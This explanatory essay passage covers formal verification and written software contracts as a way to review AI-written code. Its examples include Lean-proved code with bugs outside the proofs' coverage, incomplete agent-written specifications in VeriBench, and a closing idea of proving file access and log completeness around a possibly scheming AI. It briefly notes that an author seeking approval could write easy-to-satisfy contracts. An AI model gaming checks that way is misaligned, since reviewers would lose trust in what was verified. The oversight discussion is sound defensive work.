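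Even a proof about real code leaves out whatever the code runs on. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes tests of a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the program's own code had no memory errors. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the supporting code that Lean programs use when they run. This is a very good result for the proofs, but it also shows the need to check what they cover.

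### Reading contracts instead of changes

A software contract is an interface that people have written down and approved. It is a short, exact statement of what a piece of software may assume and what it must deliver. If proofs or automatic tests can confirm that code meets its contract, people can review the contract instead of the code.

In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) argues for this with a simple model. Suppose each change to a program relies on five recorded facts or decisions, and each record has a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes will then rest on at least one outdated record. Suppose also that reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the affected ones they read. If agents make 100 changes a day, about 5 affected changes get through. At 1,000 changes a day, about 208 do. If an automatic check covered every change and caught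 90% of the affected ones, about 23 would get through. If only 1% of the records were also out of date, instead of 5%, about 5 would.

Not every affected change is wrong, and the numbers are illustrative. Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the proposed system. But the model shows why reading every change stops working as output grows, and why short contracts can help only if somebody keeps them up to date. Nearly half of the 452 popular software projects in one sample had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations no longer existed or couldn't be found.

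Writing good contracts takes a lot of human work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing the definitions and statements people had to audit was harder than producing the proofs, and that most of the time went into making Claude's definitions readable. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that volunteers and engineers had written contracts for only a small fraction of the library when progress levelled off in late 2025. A tool that generates checks automatically then covered far more functions, but such a tool can't check whether a function does what it is supposed to do unless somebody has recorded what that is.

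AI systems can draft contracts too, though they often leave things out. In *VeriBench* (2026), Lean accepted the form of every file that two leading coding agents wrote, but the theorems in those files covered at most about 16% of what the reference specifications required. A reviewer who reads only the contract may approve every line without noticing what is missing. An author who wants approval would have an incentive to write short contracts that are easy to satisfy, so whoever writes the code shouldn't be the only one to write its contract.

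Contracts can also become too large for anyone to review. Lim and colleagues left out two widely used security libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a test covering them all would be too long to review properly.

Nobody has yet written an exact contract, short or long, for the claim that an AI system isn't scheming. But engineers can prove useful things about the software around the system, such as which files the system can reach or whether its logs are complete. Safety would then depend less on the safety assessment, because the system could do less damage if the assessment were wrong.
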